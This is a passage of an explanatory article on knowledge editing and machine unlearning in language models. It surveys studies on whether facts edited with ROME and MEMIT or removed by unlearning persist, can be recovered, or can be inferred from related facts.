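Other errors, such as giving "New York" as the colour of the Eiffel Tower, are damage no matter which facts the edit was supposed to change. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. The model produced something like "unknown" in 45% of them, gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%, and repeated the old answer in the remaining 20.5%, where the edit hadn't spread at all.

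An edit can produce an expected change for the wrong reason. If an edit moves Paris to Italy and the model then outputs that Parisians speak Italian, it may have inferred the language from the new country, or the edit may have changed the language directly. One could test this by stating in the prompt that Italy's official language is now Greek, then asking about Paris again. If the model infers the language from the country, its answer should change to Greek.

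## Can a fact be deleted, and not only replaced?

ROME and MEMIT can make a model place Paris in Italy, but a developer who wants to delete a private or dangerous fact has no new answer to replace it with. Machine unlearning aims at this kind of removal, usually by training a finished model a little further so that it loses some knowledge and keeps the rest.

If the model then stops answering "France", several things could have happened inside it. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), distinguishes suppressing an answer, weakening the information behind it and truly removing it. Overwriting the fact with a new one is a fourth possibility. This is roughly how each would look:

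| The fact is | Answer about Paris's country | Activations | Other facts that imply "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | Italy | Contain Italy in place of France | Intact, and in conflict with the new answer |
| Suppressed | Anything but France | Still contain France | Intact |
| Weakened | Usually not France | Contain a faint trace of France | Intact |
| Removed | No better than a guess | Contain no trace of the fact | Intact, unless the editor removes some of them too |

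The last column matters because a model that still places the Eiffel Tower in both Paris and France can derive that Paris is in France. Related facts also complicate the test of activations, since a probe might derive "France" from the city's language. Finding "France" in the vector therefore doesn't prove that the original fact survived.

### When only the output changes

The difference between suppressing and weakening is easiest to see in a small network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress the strengths of 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct the strengths from those numbers. They gave two features, A and B, opposite directions on the same axis, so erasing B's direction would also erase A. They then kept the compression step fixed and trained the networks to stop reconstructing B.

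In 100 such networks, the output for B fell almost to chance, ranking an input with B above one without B only 50.5% of the time. But the networks had mostly just raised the threshold that B's signal had to pass. Resetting that one threshold to its earlier value brought the figure back to 81.5%.

The result changed when the researchers also trained the compression step. In 30 networks, training on only the other 15 outputs shrank B's direction to about 1% of its original length, because B's signal had been interfering with those outputs. A linear probe could no longer detect B, but a more flexible probe still scored 72%, so B was not completely gone. Adding a little noise to the compressed numbers lowered that probe's score to 51%.

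They also prove that any linear edit removing one direction and leaving another exactly as it was must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the dot product of the two directions. The same factor lengthened the edit that moved Paris to Italy without changing its language.

Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave like their small networks, but there is evidence of suppression in language models too. A language model's last step turns a vector into one score per word. If moving the vector in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the word probabilities don't change. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use this fact to prove that a model can hold any amount of information along such a direction without affecting its output.

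To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a new output layer, called a probe, on each internal layer of models that had undergone unlearning. In one example, the model answered a question about a news story with 2004, but a probe a few layers earlier gave the correct answer, 2005. The probes were trained on 80% of the material the model was supposed to forget, so they may have learned some answers from related questions.

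Retraining also shows that unlearning can leave information in the model. One unlearning method cut a score for reproducing news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief training on a small part of the articles raised it to 41.5. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a method that also trains the model to defeat the probes, and with it the score rose only to 26.8, which is better but still isn't deletion. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that some methods for image classifiers cut accuracy on the forgotten material to 0% but left it fully restorable.

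### Facts replaced by ROME and MEMIT persist

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old fact usually survives editing with ROME and MEMIT, although both methods rewrite the weights that supposedly store it. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, then looked for weights that many different edits depend on.

After the edits, the models preferred the original answer at most 7% of the time. The researchers then switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer, depending on the model and editor, using the same positions for every fact. The models now preferred the original answer for 68% to 82% of the facts that had not been used to choose those positions. One fixed set of positions can hardly contain the answers to 1,700 new questions, so the answers must have come from information that the edits had left in the model.

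The edits also had a common effect on attention. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer to about 35 times its normal size, and attention in later layers amplified it. In Llama, the edited layer changed less, but attention to the new answer rose sharply several layers later. The later MLP layers behaved in broadly similar ways for old and new facts. Switching off the shared weights removed the sharp rise in attention, and blocking them before an edit reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

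Earlier work had treated this excess attention as a cause of side effects, such as a model answering "New York" when asked the colour of the Eiffel Tower. Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits themselves work through this attention, which makes the new answer drown out the old one. This would explain why edits often fail to change related facts, which could still depend on the old knowledge. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it on related facts.

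The results also don't show where the old facts are stored. ROME adds a change to one layer's existing weights, so the old fact could survive in that layer, in other layers or in both. Some of the edits that the researchers couldn't reverse may have overwritten the fact. But a method that leaves the original recoverable in most cases isn't good enough for erasing a home address.

### Facts that imply the deleted one

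Deleting one triple, even perfectly, may not be enough, because other facts left in the model can imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deleting the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the deleted fact using the study's rules about family relations.

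They call it deep unlearning when the deduction fails as well. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of rules and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from them. Deleting a set of facts U deeply unlearns the fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

The set U is minimal if putting back any of its facts would make k deducible again. There can be several minimal sets. To protect Camila's secret, for example, an editor could delete the target fact along with either the fact of her marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is.

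Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 fictional people with 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on the facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 targets, one at a time. Deleting a target deeply, so that it can't be deduced from the remaining facts, could require removing more than ten facts. They measured how much of the closest minimal set each method deleted, and how many of the other facts it kept. No method reached 80% on both. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the target text less likely, came close in Llama2-7b, deleting 75% of the set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. The 75% figure overstates its success, because the target can still be deduced if a single chain of facts survives.

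Deletion also removed other facts, especially those of the same kind. After gradient ascent deleted at least 80% of the set, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

Real-world facts are more loosely connected. In an earlier paper also titled *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two models unlearn 200 facts each from a database built largely on Wikipedia. Another model then judged how easily it could infer each target fact from what was left. In most cases, counting these inferences lowered the unlearning score by at least 20%. For example, one model seemed to have forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building. Inferring the architect from these links is a good guess rather than a deduction,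 since an architect can be linked to a client without having designed all its buildings.

The most thorough methods also did the most damage. In Llama3-8B, one of them scored 0.90 out of 1 for thoroughness even when inferences were counted, but only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit this damage by choosing which supporting facts to delete. Deleting one fact is enough to break a chain of supporting facts, so not every fact in it has to be deleted. Their method searches the model for chains that support the target, then looks for a set of facts whose deletion would break them all. It chooses the set for which the model's total confidence in the facts is lowest.

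They tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts in each of two recent models. The table shows the results for one unlearning method. The chain score ranges from 0 (no effect on the supporting chains) to 1 (all of them broken).

| What the researchers deleted | Chain score, Qwen3.5-27B | Neighbouring answers unchanged, Qwen3.5-27B | Chain score, Gemma 4 31B | Neighbouring answers unchanged, Gemma 4 31B |
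|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the cheapest set | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing the minimal set works well in Qwen, but in Gemma it leaves much of the support in place. The method also becomes less effective as the number of targets grows. In Qwen, the average chain score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the chains.

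The chain score counts accidental damage as success. Deleting only the targets scored 0.56 in Qwen, although the researchers hadn't tried to delete any supporting facts. The score for neighbouring answers leaves out the supporting facts, so deleting them doesn't count as damage.

If the goal is to remove one relation alone, a deletion should count even when the deleted fact can still be inferred from others. An editor who wants to delete only the country of Paris has to keep the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in France. The country of Paris can be inferred from those two facts, so an editor who wants to prevent that inference has to delete at least one of them too. No editing method can meet both goals.

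### Do well-connected facts resist deletion?

Facts with many connections might be harder to delete. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) found that this depends on the unlearning method. They built one network of characters, places and events from the seven Harry Potter books and another of US senators and related entities from Wikipedia. In each, they linked entities that the text mentions together. They then gave every question an entanglement score:

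score = Σ (number of mentions of the entity) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest central entity)

A question that names a central character and a minor character two steps away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72. The score therefore measures how many well-connected entities a question names. It doesn't measure whether facts share directions or weights inside the model, the usual meaning of entanglement in research on representations.

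Before unlearning, the four models tested were more likely to answer a question correctly if it had a higher score (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The researchers then applied two unlearning methods. One trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the real facts. The other combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs.

| | Correlation between entanglement and recall |
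|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After training on generic continuations | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.25 to −0.14 |

With generic continuations, well-connected facts were still the most likely to survive. With gradient ascent, they became the most likely to disappear in every combination of model and subject. Shah and colleagues suggest that generic continuations mainly suppress the output, while gradient ascent damages weights that many of the target facts share, which would damage well-connected facts repeatedly. The models were also more likely to replace well-connected facts with invented answers.

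To test for a causal effect, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower their scores. For each method, recall moved in the direction they expected. But naming more entities can also give the model hints, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Also, after gradient ascent, the high-scoring questions chosen for this test had 37% recall before rewording and the low-scoring ones had 13%, the opposite of what the researchers would expect from the negative correlation.

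### Can training make knowledge separable?

All these studies use existing models. A more direct way to test whether shared structure makes deletion harder is to train models that differ in how much of this structure they have. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six such models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia.

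The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in every layer for biology. During the special training, articles on biology could change only this reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the model had to learn to work without it. The remaining articles changed all the weights as usual. One model had no special training, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. The longer a model had the special training, the further apart its vectors for biology and for other topics were.

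They then used three methods to unlearn biology from each model. For each method, they compared how much worse the models became at predicting other text after the same loss of biology knowledge:

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the most separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less likely while training on other text | About 4 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations for biology towards random directions | About 4 times lower |
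| Weight divergence | Moves the weights far from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges |

This is the best evidence so far that shared structure causes some of the damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. With representation misdirection, though, the model with only 20% special training did about as well as the most separated ones. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closer to biology, separation again cut the damage from weighted gradient ascent to about a quarter, but made no clear difference for representation misdirection.

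Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. For example, it was designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few known weights, which could by itself make unlearning easier. The experiment also tested a whole field of knowledge in small models, so it doesn't show that training could separate individual facts, such as the country of Paris and its language.

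*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which introduced this form of training, found that it removed biology with less harm to other knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data did. But a model needed more computing power to predict other text equally well. Developers also have to decide before training what might need to be removed. The labels needn't be complete, because unlabelled biology text still changed mostly the reserved weights.

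Labeling a single relation would be much harder than labeling a field like biology. The phrase "Paris, the capital of France" gives both the city's country and the country's capital, so a rule that sends whole articles to one part of the network can't separate the two relations. Training would have to separate facts within a sentence, which none of these studies tried.
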